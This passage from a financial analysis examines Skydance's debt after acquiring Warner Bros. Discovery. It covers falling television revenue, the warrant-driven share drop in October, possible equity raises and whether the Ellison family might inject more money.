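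*SKYD*, a report by the investment research firm Morningstar, supports part of management's case. Morningstar considered Skydance much better placed to succeed in the long run than Paramount had been, but thought Paramount had paid too much for WBD and that the debt brought "substantial risk".

### Shrinking television and weak films

Skydance published its first results after the closing on 9 November 2026. They covered July to September, before Paramount owned WBD, so they are of little use for judging whether the combined company can pay its debts. Paramount's revenue rose 5% to $7.0 billion, and its EBITDA was $1.0 billion, or 14% of revenue. Net profit was only $73 million. *Skydance Sinks 9% as Warner Bros. Film Slump Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) reports that this included a $514 million gain on derivatives, largely offset by one-off costs and a tax charge.

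Television was the weak point, with revenue down 7%. Advertising fell 8%, and fees from cable and satellite companies fell 5% as subscribers left. Yet television's EBITDA margin was 34%, far higher than that of the company as a whole. WBD added many more cable channels to this shrinking business.

A small fall in television revenue can cause a much larger percentage fall in earnings, because many costs stay the same. If a television business earns $3.4 billion on revenue of $10 billion, a 7% fall in revenue with no cost cuts would reduce earnings by 21%, to $2.7 billion. Skydance can limit the fall by spending less on programmes and staff, but some of the planned $6 billion in savings would then only replace lost television earnings, leaving less to reduce leverage.

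Warner Bros. films are the more immediate problem. Skydance's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, said they would reduce EBITDA by $200 million in the last quarter of 2026. The forecast included films not yet released, and *Dune: Part Three* does not open until 18 December. The reduction is less than 2% of a year's EBITDA, and a single poor quarter is normal in the film business.

Skydance's shares still fell 8.7% to $7.94 the next day, cutting its market value by nearly $4 billion, about 19 times the expected loss of EBITDA. Investors may have concluded that the films would do badly for longer, or that Skydance had less room for mistakes than they had thought. David Ellison told investors, "Growing our business and paying down debt are our top priorities".

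The two aims compete for money. Manfredi reported that Skydance plans to spend more than $30 billion a year on films, programmes and other content. If it protects that budget, most of the savings must come from staff, offices, technology and marketing. Fischer wrote that people in the industry feared that job cuts could be huge. If half of the $6 billion in savings came from job cuts, and each job cost $150,000 a year (both assumptions), Skydance would have to cut 20,000 jobs. The settlement with the states also limits how much it can cut from the studios, because it requires at least 30 films a year and more American production.

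### Why the shares fell in October

Skydance's shares fell nearly 3% in their first session under the new name and another 8% in the second, before recovering somewhat, according to LoGiurato's *The Skydance Squeeze* (2026). On 14 October they fell more than 25% during the day and closed 22.2% lower, at $7.06.

Most of the fall on 14 October was probably technical, because the shares had begun to trade without the warrants. *Skydance потеряла четверть стоимости из-за раздачи варрантов*, by Влад аналитик, cites Variety as reporting that the New York Stock Exchange valued the warrants at $2.20 and lowered the previous closing price to account for them.

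The shares fell 22.2% to $7.06, so they had been at about $9.07 and lost $2.01. Outside investors owned roughly 530 million shares and received 470.7 million warrants, or about nine-tenths of a warrant per share. That fraction of a warrant was worth around $1.95, so a shareholder who kept both had about $9.01 per share at the end of the day, almost the same as before. This assumes that the 22.2% was measured from the price before the exchange's adjustment. If the exchange had already subtracted the warrants' value, the 22.2% was a real loss.

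The investors who paid $12 each for new shares had no warrants to offset the fall, and they had paid well above the market price even before 14 October. By about 22 November the shares had fallen to $6.20, according to InTickers' *Skydance Corporation (SKYD) Stock Analysis*, an automated stock report. At that price, the shares the Ellisons had bought for about $17 billion were worth $8.8 billion, and the $47 billion issue was worth about $24 billion.

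These are paper losses, and the share price doesn't change what Skydance owes. Morningstar estimated in October, after adjusting for the warrants, that the shares were worth $12, but they traded for much less. With so much debt, small changes in the estimated value of the businesses have a large effect on the value of the shares. If the businesses are worth $110 billion and net debt is $80 billion, the shares are worth $30 billion. A 10% rise or fall in the value of the businesses would then raise or lower the value of the shares by 37%.

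### Elon Musk and other sources of new equity

In late October, Elon Musk was reported to have invested $1 billion in Skydance. The shares rose and then gave up their gains, according to *Skydance shares reverse gains after report of $1 billion Musk investment*. A billion dollars would pay Skydance's interest for about two months, but the company received nothing if Musk bought shares from an existing investor. His name could still encourage other investors, though the share price suggests that any such effect was brief.

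Raising enough equity to reduce Skydance's debt meaningfully would heavily dilute existing shareholders. To raise $10 billion at $6.20 a share, the company would have to issue about 1.6 billion shares, increasing its share count by nearly a third. That would cut net debt by an eighth and save perhaps $700 million a year in interest.

The Gulf state funds could provide part of that, but federal limits on foreign ownership restrict how much they can buy. If they already own 40% of the shares and no other foreigners own any, they could buy about $5.8 billion of new shares at $6.20 each before reaching the 49.5% limit. Other foreign shareholders would reduce that amount.

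### Whether the Ellisons would have to add money

No published agreement requires the Ellisons to give Skydance more money. Larry Ellison's guarantee, including his promise of extra equity, ended after the deal closed. If Skydance defaulted, its lenders could claim the company's assets but not his Oracle shares, unless he had signed a separate guarantee.

The family does have strong reasons to help. It invested about $17 billion in the WBD purchase and controls the company, including CBS and CNN. In a bankruptcy, creditors would probably take most of the ownership, and the family could lose control. Ellison also agreed to an unlimited commitment of extra equity to win the deal, which suggests he was willing to pay heavily for his son's company.

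But lenders cannot assume that Ellison would pay just because he can. His family would have the least financial reason to help when Skydance needed it most. Suppose the businesses were worth $75 billion and net debt was $80 billion. If the family put in $10 billion to repay debt, the company would owe $70 billion and its shares would be worth $5 billion. The other $5 billion would in effect have gone to the lenders, by making their loans safer. The family might do better to put in new equity only if lenders agreed to be repaid later or to accept less money.

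Oracle's lower share price means Ellison would have to pledge more shares to help Skydance, but it does not yet prevent him from helping. To borrow $10 billion against shares worth twice the loan, he would have had to pledge about 186 million Oracle shares at the 2 December price, a quarter of those not already pledged. At Oracle's record price, 61 million would have been enough. Assuming he already owes $20 billion on the same terms, his whole stake could secure the combined $30 billion as long as Oracle's shares stayed above about $52, less than half their 2 December price.

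Larry Ellison could also sell other investments, or lend Skydance money instead of buying shares. But some of his wealth could fall in value at the same time as Skydance. Another rise in interest rates could lower the prices of all the shares he has reportedly pledged, increase the cost of his own loans and make it harder for Skydance to refinance its debt.
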